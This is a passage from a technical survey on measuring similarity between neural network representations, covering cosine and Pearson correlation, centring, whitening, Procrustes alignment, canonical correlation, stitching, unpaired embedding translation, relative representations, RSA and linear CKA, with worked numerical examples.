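The vectors (4, 2, −2, −4) and (4, 2, −4, −2) share the component (3, 3, −3, −3) and have a cosine of 36/40 = 0.9. Subtracting each vector's own mean changes nothing, because both means are already zero, so the Pearson correlation is also 0.9. Subtracting the shared component instead leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), whose cosine is 0.

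Commonly used word vectors behave like this example. In *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* (2019), Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues showed that cosine and Pearson correlation are essentially equivalent for these vectors. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) explains that this is because the average entry of each vector is close to zero. Parupudi found that the two measures also ranked pairs of sentence vectors in almost exactly the same order. A Pearson correlation between two such vectors therefore still includes any mean vector the items share.

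Cosine and Pearson correlation can differ greatly for ratings on an all-positive scale. The textbook ratings of "heartbreak" and "courageous" have a cosine of 0.89 but a Pearson correlation of −0.99. Three ratings per word are too few to conclude much from that correlation, which is also meaningful only if pleasantness, intensity and control share a scale on which averaging them makes sense.

### What centring can hide

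Centring makes the vectors add up to zero. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K centred vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between different vectors is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the model has learned. For ten class averages, that is −0.11. Some researchers had read values near −1/(K − 1) as evidence that training pushes classes as far apart as possible. The paper withdraws this evidence, which had appeared in an earlier report by the same authors. Individual cosines can still be informative after centring.

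Centring can also reverse a real difference between groups. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which some people wrote short stories after seeing an idea from an AI system. Under all three encoders tested, those stories were more alike than stories written without AI when the vectors were uncentred, but less alike after centring.

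The reversal happened because the AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, so their centred vectors were short. Dividing by length magnified the small differences between them. Suppose two ordinary stories differ from the average by (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two unusual ones by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The centred cosine is 0 for the ordinary stories, which are almost identical, and 0.8 for the unusual ones, which are about fourteen times as far apart. Liu and Shu therefore recommend measuring the squared distance from each text to its group's average, which centring doesn't change.

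A single average may also fail to describe the whole set. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths and encoded them with DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare sentences. The average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. After centring, it was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupied their own region away from the overall average, so the cosine still depended on length after centring, but in a different way.

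### When a few coordinates dominate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the anisotropy in four language models to a few coordinates. A cosine is the sum of uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖) over the coordinates, so they could calculate each one's contribution. In two layers of one model, XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average cosine between random words. One coordinate in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero and typically varied by less than 1.

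A large coordinate that is nearly the same for every item raises all the cosines, but the other coordinates still determine how the cosines differ between pairs. A coordinate that varies a lot determines which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinate and recomputed the cosines. The new cosines explained 99.8% of the variance in the original ones for word2vec, but only 2.8% for XLNet's final layer.

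Centring removes a coordinate's average but not its variation. It brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied most. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, worked best overall and improved agreement in every layer except BERT's early ones. Replacing each value by its rank within the vector, so that a coordinate of 180 counts only as the largest, helped in every layer, though often by less than standardising did.

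Parupudi's experiment shows when ranking is worthwhile. The useful diagnostic was the share of total variance in the coordinate that varies most. In ten encoders that share was below 1%, and the best alternative measure beat cosine by only 0.001 in rank correlation with the labels. In the other nine the share was higher, cosine's correlation averaged only 0.324, and the best alternative beat it by 0.055 on average. In GPT-2, the extreme case, one coordinate held 41% of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996.

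A high cosine between random pairs is a weaker warning sign than a dominant coordinate. Pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.70 in the encoder E5-large and 0.57 in Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model. But the largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance in E5-large and 15% in Qwen, and only Qwen did better with a different measure. Cosine was hard to beat for most encoders trained to compare texts by cosine. Xu and Leiva (2025), in *Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval*, likewise found that cosine beat three standard distances for matching images with captions.

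Dominant coordinates are still common in transformers, the networks behind most language models. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every transformer examined so far, a handful of coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical, and that these values are concentrated at a single token position. These values can ruin a comparison that averages over tokens. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), including the first token gave almost any two words, even random ones, a cosine of about 1.000, so the researchers left it out.

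Feature directions can have the same problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracted a direction for negation in each of four languages from Google's Gemma 3 models. In two of the models, a single coordinate substantially inflated the cosines between languages, so the researchers set it to zero before comparing the directions. A coordinate that distorts cosines may still matter to the model. Removing the dominant coordinates barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites later work in which removing massive activations made models worse.

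Brzozowski and Chung object to standardising because it treats the coordinate axes as special. They argue that the axes inside a transformer are only an arbitrary way of storing the weights, and that centring is enough. The objection is sound in principle, but ordinary training does favour particular axes, as the outliers on individual coordinates show. One team largely avoided these outliers in a 1.4-billion-parameter model by choosing an optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) that doesn't favour any axes. Standardising is therefore reasonable when a few coordinates dominate, but harder to justify otherwise.

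### Whitening and the Mahalanobis metric

Standardising equalises the variance of each coordinate but leaves the correlations between coordinates. Whitening removes both. If μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, the d × d table of how the coordinates vary together, the whitened version of a representation z is

w = Σ^(−1/2)(z − μ)

For two centred vectors u and v, the cosine after whitening is

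uᵀΣ⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v))

The whitened cosine is Cain's formula from the previous section with G = Σ⁻¹, which makes it the cosine under the Mahalanobis metric. For example, suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. Whitening turns the centred vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.

Whitening also makes the cosine insensitive to stretching the space, or to any other invertible linear map. If an invertible matrix D changes every representation from z to Dz, the covariance becomes DΣDᵀ. The numerator becomes uᵀDᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹Dv, which simplifies to the original uᵀΣ⁻¹v, and D cancels from the denominator in the same way. Centring label vectors removes only a shift common to all of them, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

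Whitening doesn't determine a unique rotation. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that rotating whitened vectors gives another whitened set with the same dot products. All versions of whitening therefore give the same cosines within one system, but whitening two systems separately doesn't align their axes.

Researchers also have to choose which vectors' covariance to use for whitening. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the covariance of the model's output token vectors to compare concept directions. The resulting "causal inner product" is meant to make the directions of two concepts perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently.

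### What whitening costs

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions in which the data barely vary. Ahnouch and Elaachak calculated how this changes the share of the centred vectors' squared length that lies in the k leading directions out of d. That share equals those directions' share of the variance before whitening and exactly k/d afterwards. In one version of CLIP, the share in the 95 leading directions out of 768 fell from 66% to 12%. The other 673 directions, which Ahnouch and Elaachak say the encoder treats as noise, then dominate the comparison.

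A common remedy is to limit how much whitening amplifies low-variance directions. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds 0.0001 to each direction's variance before taking the inverse square root. A direction with a variance of 0.000001 is then multiplied by about 100 instead of 1,000, while one with a variance of 0.01 is hardly affected.

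Using too few items makes the problem worse. If the covariance comes from only three items in a plane, whitening leaves them 120 degrees apart wherever they started, unless they lie on one line. In general, d + 1 items in d coordinates end up with a cosine of −1/d for every pair. This erases the original arrangement, so whitening needs many more items than coordinates.

Whether the lost variance matters depends on the model. Parupudi removed the ten leading directions from each encoder, a milder step than whitening. In the nine encoders with a dominant coordinate, the cosine's average rank correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. In the other ten, it fell by 0.014 because the leading directions carried useful information. Removing ten random directions had little effect on the advantage of other measures over the cosine, so the gain came from removing the leading directions specifically.

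*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that whitening reduced classification accuracy for every model and dataset tested, by up to 11 points, and improved sentence-similarity scores for only some models. Whitening can also change the sign of a result. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applied it to tests that measure social bias from the cosines between groups of words, and GPT-2's scores on two of the tests went from −0.58 to 0.69 and from −0.54 to 0.81. The conclusion therefore depends on the normalisation, and we can't tell from the reversals alone which sign is right.

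### Splitting a cosine into separate axes

The sum over coordinates that reveals a dominant coordinate can also show what two items have in common, if the axes have recognisable meanings. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) whitened a set of 300-coordinate word vectors, then rotated them using independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding axes that are as statistically independent as possible. They named each axis after the words with the highest values on it.

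"Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 in this space. When their vectors are scaled to length 1, the two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis that Yamagiwa and colleagues call "spectrum". The product, 0.296, is that axis's contribution to the cosine. The contribution of a typical axis has a standard deviation of 1/300, or about 0.003. After correction for the number of axes, only "spectrum" and "chemistry" (0.030) contributed more than chance would explain.

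Another rotation of the whitened vectors gives the same 0.485 but divides it differently. With the axes from principal component analysis, which follow the directions of greatest variance, the total is made up of many small contributions. The axis names also depend on how the researchers read the top words, so this method helps to interpret a cosine but doesn't prove that the model uses the named concepts.

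### Translating a raw cosine into a human rating

Another approach leaves the vectors unchanged and works out what a given cosine means for a given model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared the cosines from six sentence encoders with human similarity ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. A cut-off of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, although all six ranked the pairs about equally well.

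Tacheny then used 5,749 rated pairs to fit, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts its cosines into predicted human ratings. On new pairs from the same benchmark, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings fell from as much as 0.359 to at most 0.039. Among pairs scoring at least 0.8, the share that people also rated that highly rose from between 29% and 73%, depending on the encoder, to between 79% and 86%.

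The calibrated values did not carry over to two datasets whose ratings were collected under other instructions. For three of the six encoders, they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were, though the encoders still agreed with one another much better than before calibration. Calibration applies an increasing function, which can't change the order of the pairs, so it can't fix a cosine that depends on one dominant coordinate. It also needs human ratings of the thing being compared, which exist for pairs of sentences but rarely for pairs of models.

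### What a paper needs to report

Even when a paper states its procedure, the researchers may have used a different one. Brzozowski and Chung checked the public code for a method meant to make sparse autoencoders more consistent between training runs. The paper describing the method reports standardising the activations, but the code neither standardised nor centred them.

To make a cosine reproducible, researchers need to give:

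- the layer, the token positions and the way they combined tokens into one vector, including whether they kept the first token;
- the items from which they computed the average and the covariance, and whether each system or group had its own;
- every normalisation step in order, with any coordinates they removed and any constant they added to the variances;
- the average cosine between random pairs and the share of variance in the largest coordinate, calculated on the vectors they compared.

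Liu and Shu add that when centred and uncentred measures disagree in sign, researchers should report both and find out why before choosing one.

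## Fitting a map from one system to the other before taking the cosine

A cosine compares two vectors in the same space, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out. To compare separately trained systems, researchers therefore fit a map from one system's space to the other's, like the rotation in the earlier cat-and-dog example, and then take the cosine between the mapped vectors and the other system's vectors.

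The maps researchers allow determine which representations count as the same. If they allow only a reordering of the units, two systems match only when their units correspond one to one. If they allow any rotation, the systems match when their items have the same arrangement. If they allow any linear map, the systems can match even when one is a stretched version of the other. A broader set of maps fits the same items at least as closely, so a cosine of 0.8 after a linear map is weaker evidence of similarity than 0.8 after a rotation.

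### How to fit and test a map

A careful comparison has five steps:

1. Show the same items to both systems, which gives one pair of vectors per item.
2. Set some pairs aside and keep the rest for fitting.
3. Centre each system on the average of its fitting items, and find the map that brings the first system's vectors closest to the second's.
4. Apply the map to the first system's held-out vectors, and take the cosine between each result and the second system's own vector for that item.
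5. Repeat the procedure with the pairs shuffled, so that "cat" in one system goes with, say, "carburettor" in the other.

The held-out items shouldn't be near copies of the items used to fit the map. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted maps between language models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no stem with the first group. Otherwise, fitting a map on "dogs" would have made "dog" an easy test.

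### Reordering and rotating

The strictest map in common use is a permutation, which pairs each unit in one network with one unit in the other. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) notes that finding the best permutation is a standard matching problem with an exact solution. A permutation fails when one network uses two units to represent what the other represents with one.

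A rotation can handle that case. Let X and Y be the centred n × d grids of the two systems, with one row per item. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the matrix R that makes ‖XR − Y‖² as small as possible, subject to RᵀR = I. This condition allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Multiplying out the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, and tr(RᵀXᵀY) is the sum, over all items, of the dot product between the rotated vector and its partner. The best rotation therefore makes this sum as large as possible.

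The singular value decomposition solves the problem. It writes any square matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, the sum becomes tr(VᵀRᵀUΣ). The matrix VᵀRᵀU is itself orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when it is the identity. That happens when

R = UVᵀ

and the sum then equals the total of the singular values, the diagonal entries of Σ. If the systems have different widths, researchers can add zeros to the narrower one.

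Dividing this total by ‖X‖‖Y‖ gives the Procrustes score, which is the cosine between the two grids, each read as one long vector, after the best rotation. Williams and colleagues convert this score into an angle. The angle is a proper distance, so if network A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. Clustering methods rely on this property to group networks.

### A single score or an average of cosines

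The Procrustes score and the average of the per-item cosines can be far apart, because the score weights each item's cosine by the product of its two vector lengths:

score = Σ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖ cosᵢ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

Suppose six items have these centred vectors:

| Item | First system | Second system | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−10, 0) | (−10, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
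| 4 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| 5 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | −1 |
| 6 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

The two systems represent one large distinction the same way, but their representations of the small one are unrelated. No rotation improves the fit. The average cosine is 0.33, but the Procrustes score is 200/204 = 0.98 because the two long items account for almost all of it.

The two numbers are equal if every centred vector is scaled to length 1 before the fit. A paper that reports "cosine after Procrustes alignment" should specify which number that is.

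### Linear maps and canonical correlation

Linear regression drops the condition on R and uses any matrix B that minimises ‖XB − Y‖². The result depends on the direction of the map. If one system encodes colour and shape and the other encodes only colour, the first can predict the second perfectly, but not the reverse.

Canonical correlation analysis treats both systems alike. It finds the pair of directions, one in each system, along which the items' positions correlate most strongly. It then finds the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The mean canonical correlation averages the correlations over all the pairs. Williams and colleagues show that it equals the Procrustes score after whitening both systems, so a direction with 0.1% of the variance counts as much as one with 60%. Some variants first discard the directions with little variance, or give them less weight.

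Comparing a rotation with a linear map shows how two systems differ. Murphy and Brostow gave each word a vector pointing in the direction that most raises a model's tendency to produce that word. They carried these vectors from one language model to another, added them to the second model's activations, and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They correlated these changes with the ones caused by the second model's own vectors. In the middle layers, the rank correlation was 0.78 for a rotation, 0.85 for the best linear map, and no higher than 0 for a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. Whitening the vectors, rotating them and giving them the second model's covariance raised the rotation's correlation from 0.78 to 0.84, so the linear map's advantage came almost entirely from stretching particular directions.

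*DuoJEPA* (2026) similarly found that an unconstrained linear map between two self-supervised models was at most marginally better than a rotation with one scale factor. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives such results some theoretical support by proving that, for one family of training methods, models of different kinds of data learn representations that differ by a rotation. The proof requires both models to train on pairs of observations that relate the same states of the world, which ordinary training data may not provide.

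A rotation that does nearly as well as the best linear map doesn't show that two systems are alike, because both maps may be poor. Murphy and Brostow also mapped word vectors into image classifiers that had never seen text. Word vectors mapped by the rotation had 84% of the effect of those mapped by the linear map, but only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors.

Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map fully connects vision and language. They prove that a linear map can send every concept's vector in one system exactly to that concept's vector in the other if and only if every linear relation among the first system's vectors also holds among the second's. For example, if "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first system, it must do so in the second. They tested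 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The right answer was among the ten nearest concepts more than 75% of the time in every text model, but less than 45% of the time in every vision model. This rules out an exact map, which was never likely between real models, but a partial map may still be useful, as the transfer into image classifiers suggests. *Nature vs. Nurture* found limits even among image models, where how well linear adapters translated between models depended on their architecture and training.

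### When a linear map fits anything

The condition that Gideoni and colleagues prove also explains how a linear fit can go wrong. If the first system's vectors are linearly independent, there are no linear relations that the second system's vectors must satisfy, so a linear map can carry the first set onto any vectors.

Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) in one system and the unrelated vectors (3, −1) and (−2, 5) in another. The matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−5, 6) maps the first system's vectors exactly onto the second's, so both cosines are 1. A third item has the vectors (0, 1) and (4, 2). The same matrix maps (0, 1) to (−5, 6), whose cosine with (4, 2) is −0.23.

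The same thing happens on any scale. If a researcher draws 500 random vectors with 768 coordinates, they will almost certainly have no linear relations, so

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y

satisfies XW = Y for any Y whatsoever. Every cosine on the fitting items is 1, and the cosines on new random items average about 0. Anyone who reports only the first number has found perfect alignment between two sets of noise.

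Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove a general version of this. Consider any similarity measure s that stays the same when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument. If X and Y are two representations of n items and both have rank n, meaning that their n vectors have no linear relations, then

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z

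Canonical correlation gives the same score when a representation is multiplied by any invertible matrix. Such a measure generally gives a trained network and a random one the same score once a layer has at least as many units as the study has images, as layers of convolutional networks often do. With n images and at least n units, the two networks' activation matrices X and Y can both have rank n, and some invertible matrix then turns X into Y.

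The theorem is a reason not to use a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that, although a network can undo such a map before a linear readout, the map still affects training, because gradient descent learns faster along directions with more variance. Networks trained from different random starts also have similar leading directions. A measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives two networks that agree only on their leading directions the same score as two that agree only on minor ones. Kornblith and colleagues therefore recommend a measure that ignores only rotations and uniform scaling.

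Held-out items reveal overfitting, but preventing it takes many more items than coordinates, or a penalty on large weights, as in ridge regression. A rotation is safer because it can't change lengths or angles, but it can still overfit. In the late layers Murphy and Brostow studied, the Procrustes score was 0.77 for true pairs and 0.40 for shuffled ones. Williams and colleagues found that the rotation-based distance between two convolutional layers was still growing after they had used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a smaller sample would have made the layers look more alike.

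### Stitching two networks together

Stitching tests a map by using it to connect the first layers of one network to the last layers of another. The map is a small trainable layer, usually affine (linear plus a constant shift), and the original layers stay frozen while it is trained. If the combined network classifies images about as well as the second network did, researchers have often concluded that the two representations are similar.

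Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, show that this conclusion can be badly wrong. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched layers within each network. When they fed the output of a ResNet's eighth and last block into its second block, the stitched network kept 100% of its accuracy. By this measure the first and last blocks are the same, although early layers respond to generic visual patterns and the last one sorts images into classes.

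They also checked whether each layer was most similar to itself, a minimal requirement for a similarity measure. Stitching met this requirement for only 64% of the ResNet layers and 24% of the transformer layers.

The problem is that the stitching layer's training rewards correct classification, whether or not the mapped vectors resemble anything the receiving network normally produces. A separate detector could perfectly distinguish the first block's own vectors from those stitched from the last block. Since the last block has already sorted the images by class, the map probably only has to produce some input that triggers the right class.

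Balogh and Jelasity address this by fitting the map directly, minimising the distance between the mapped vectors and the receiving network's own. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. A harder test was to match each layer to its counterpart in another ResNet trained from a different random start. Direct matching identified the correct layer 93% of the time, task-trained stitching 35%, and a version of canonical correlation 12.5%, which is chance level for eight layers.

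Procrustes distance scored only 19%, a poor result for a method with so much theory in its favour. But the formula Balogh and Jelasity give doesn't divide by the norms of the two activation matrices, so some layers may have come out closest only because their activations were small.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that agreement between two systems' similarity tables limits the error after stitching, so similar representations should stitch well, but the converse doesn't hold. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) notes that a successful map may produce only a small set of vectors sufficient for the task, so its success doesn't show that the two networks perform the task in the same way.

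### Maps fitted without paired items

All these methods require knowing which vectors belong to the same item. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors between two encoders' spaces using two collections of vectors computed from different texts. The motivating case is a leaked database of text vectors, where an attacker knows neither the texts nor the encoder.

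vec2vec carries each encoder's vectors into a shared space and out again into the other encoder's space. Its training combines four objectives:

- A second network learns to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should return unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also return unchanged.
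- The dot products between texts should stay the same after translation.

The first objective gives the translated vectors the right overall distribution but doesn't put each text in its proper place within it. For one pair of encoders, removing either of the last two objectives cut the share of correct matches from 91% to 0%.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on texts whose true vectors they knew. Across five text encoders, the average cosine between translated and true vectors ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The translated vector was closer to its true counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the encoders. Without translation, the cosine was close to 0 for encoders built on different base models. For encoders that shared the base model BERT, it was 0.38 to 0.68, and the untranslated vector was already closest to its true counterpart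 at least 99% of the time, so success on those pairs is little evidence that the method works.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) then showed that a nearly orthogonal linear map is enough. The method centres the vectors, scales them to length 1 and groups each collection into clusters. It matches the clusters by comparing the cosines among them, uses the matched clusters to guess which vectors correspond, and fits a Procrustes rotation to the guessed pairs. Repeating the last two steps improves the map. The whole method takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a GPU.

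The results for translating from one encoder, Granite, to another, GTE, show how little the average cosine says about whether a translation is correct:

| Translation from Granite to GTE | Average cosine | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% |
| vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% |
| vec2vec on medical records | 0.85 | 8% |
| mini-vec2vec, centred vectors | 0.56 | 98% |

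The optimal transport baseline receives the true GTE vectors and only has to pair them with the Granite ones. It paired essentially none correctly but still scored a cosine of 0.85, probably because GTE's vectors share a large average vector. Dar removes that average, which accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length in these encoders, so the cosines are lower even though the matches are better.

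Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages, and it did far worse on medical records. It also did poorly with the image-and-caption model CLIP, finding almost no correct matches from GTE to CLIP. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. With 10,000 vectors from one of the encoders instead of a million, only 1% of matches were correct. Dar's method occasionally settled on a worse solution for one pair of encoders, with about 90% of matches correct.

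The approach also works between different people's brain responses, at least to pictures. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) fitted rotations from one person's responses to another's without paired samples. The rotations matched responses correctly 78% of the time. Making the rotations consistent across all pairs of people raised this to 82%.

### Describing items by their cosines to shared anchors

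One can also avoid fitting a map altogether. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of anchor items and describe every other item by its cosines to them. With anchors a₁ to a_k, the relative representation of an item x is

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_k))

Each system computes these cosines in its own space, but the resulting lists can be compared entry by entry because both systems use the same items as anchors. Suppose the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an item is (3, 4). Its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). Rotating everything by 90 degrees moves the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the item to (−4, 3). The item's old and new vectors have a cosine of 0, but its relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8).

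Relative representations consist of cosines, so rotating or uniformly scaling a system leaves them unchanged. Uneven stretching changes them, and so does adding a constant vector, which is why the systems need centring first.

Moschella and colleagues compared about 20,000 words in two standard sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01. With 300 random words as anchors, the average cosine between a word's two relative representations was 0.86.

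That figure needs a baseline, because even unrelated relative representations can have a high cosine. If a typical word's cosines to the anchors average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the cosine between two unrelated relative representations is about 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, since both consist mostly of the same constant. The ranking of neighbours is better evidence, because a shared constant can't explain why, for most words, the closest relative representation in the other set belonged to the same word.

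The choice of anchors matters as well. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, compared distances between texts under different encoders. The correlation was above 0.8 for short distances but nearly zero for long ones, so a text's distances to remote anchors are of little use for locating it in the other encoder's space. They describe each text by its distances to many small sets of anchors and choose the match by a vote across the sets. Starting from 15 known pairs, they recovered more than 90% of the matches between two encoders on a set of financial texts.

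One rotation can match texts well between encoders that disagree about long distances, partly because finding the right match requires only that near neighbours agree. A comparison of whole systems has to include distant pairs too. If every item serves as an anchor, each item's relative representation is its row in the system's similarity table.

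## Comparing tables of similarities instead of vectors

Researchers can compare the two systems' similarity tables instead of fitting a map between the systems. The entries of the two tables correspond even when the systems differ in width or orientation.

### From vectors to tables to one score

Suppose two systems represent four items like this:

| Item | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 3, 4) |
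| Horse | (2, −1, 5) | (1, −2, 3, 4) |
| Car | (−2, 1, 5) | (−1, 2, 3, 4) |
| Bus | (−2, −1, 5) | (−1, −2, 3, 4) |

In both systems, the first unit separates animals from vehicles and the second separates small things from large ones. The other units respond equally to everything. System A gives more weight to the animal–vehicle distinction, and System B gives more weight to size.

Centring sets the constant units to zero. The dot products between all pairs of centred vectors then form a 4 × 4 table for each system. Only four kinds of entry occur, and each fills four of the sixteen cells:

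| Pairs of items | Dot product in A | Dot product in B |
|---|---|---|
| Each item with itself | 5 | 5 |
| Cat–horse and car–bus | 3 | −3 |
| Cat–car and horse–bus | −3 | 3 |
| Cat–bus and horse–car | −5 | −5 |

Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 4 × (25 − 9 − 9 + 25) = 128. The squared length of each table, read as a vector, is 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272, so the cosine between the tables is 128/272 ≈ 0.47.

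Without centring, the constant units would add 25 to every entry in both tables, and the cosine would be 0.99. Almost all of that agreement would come from units that don't distinguish between the items.

Rotating all of a system's vectors together does not change the score. If R is a rotation, (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so every dot product stays the same. Reflecting the space or reordering the units also preserves the dot products. Tripling all of a system's vectors multiplies every entry in its table by nine but does not change the cosine.

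Stretching some directions more than others changes the score. System B is System A with the first unit halved, the second doubled and the constant spread over two units. A linear map can convert one system exactly into the other, but their similarity tables have a cosine of only 0.47. This sensitivity is a fault only if the researcher does not count the emphasis on each distinction as part of the representation.

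### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists have compared tables in this way since 2008, when Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) describes RSA in three steps. A researcher computes a dissimilarity for every pair of items, compares the resulting table with the one each model predicts, and tests statistically which model fits best. The tables are symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so for n items the comparison uses only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above it.

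Researchers fill in the tables with either dissimilarities or similarities. Common measures of dissimilarity are Euclidean distance, Mahalanobis distance, one minus the Pearson correlation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell two items apart. For tables of similarities, *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), which compares algorithms that learn from rewards, describes the cosine as the typical choice.

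They also have to choose how to compare the tables, which can matter just as much. In the four-item example, the squared distances for cat–horse, car–bus, cat–car, horse–bus, cat–bus and horse–car are (4, 4, 16, 16, 20, 20) in System A and (16, 16, 4, 4, 20, 20) in System B. Three standard comparisons give very different scores:

| Comparison | What it ignores | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | A common scale factor | 0.79 |
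| Pearson correlation | A common scale factor and a constant added to every distance | −0.04 |
| Spearman rank correlation | Everything except the order of the distances | 0.50 |

The cosine is high partly because distances are never negative, so even unrelated distance tables have a positive cosine. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend choosing a measure based on what the model predicts. A model that predicts only which pairs are further apart should be tested with a rank correlation. One that predicts the ratios between distances can be tested with a cosine, provided that zero in the data means "no difference".

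### Linear CKA and the RV coefficient

The score of 0.47 is the linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the two systems. Let X and Y be their n-row grids of representations, and let H be the matrix that subtracts each column's average. The centred similarity tables are K = HXXᵀH and L = HYYᵀH, and

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Statisticians call the same quantity the RV coefficient. It is also the measure that Kornblith and colleagues recommended for neural networks.

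If X and Y are already centred, CKA can also be calculated from the units:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of XᵀY measures how one unit's activity varies with that of a unit in the other system. Squaring the entries removes their signs, so linear CKA is never negative and runs from 0 to 1. Adding up the squares makes the order of the units irrelevant. This version also requires less computation when there are many items. For 10,000 images and two layers of 500 units, each table between units has 250,000 entries, while each table between images has 100 million.

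Physicists use nearly the same formula. *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine* (Yoshino, 2023) compares a "teacher" network with "student" networks trained to reproduce its outputs, where every unit outputs +1 or −1. The simple overlap multiplies each unit's outputs in the two networks and averages the products. In the hidden layers it averages zero even for equivalent networks, because flipping the signs of a unit and of the weights into and out of it leaves later layers unchanged.

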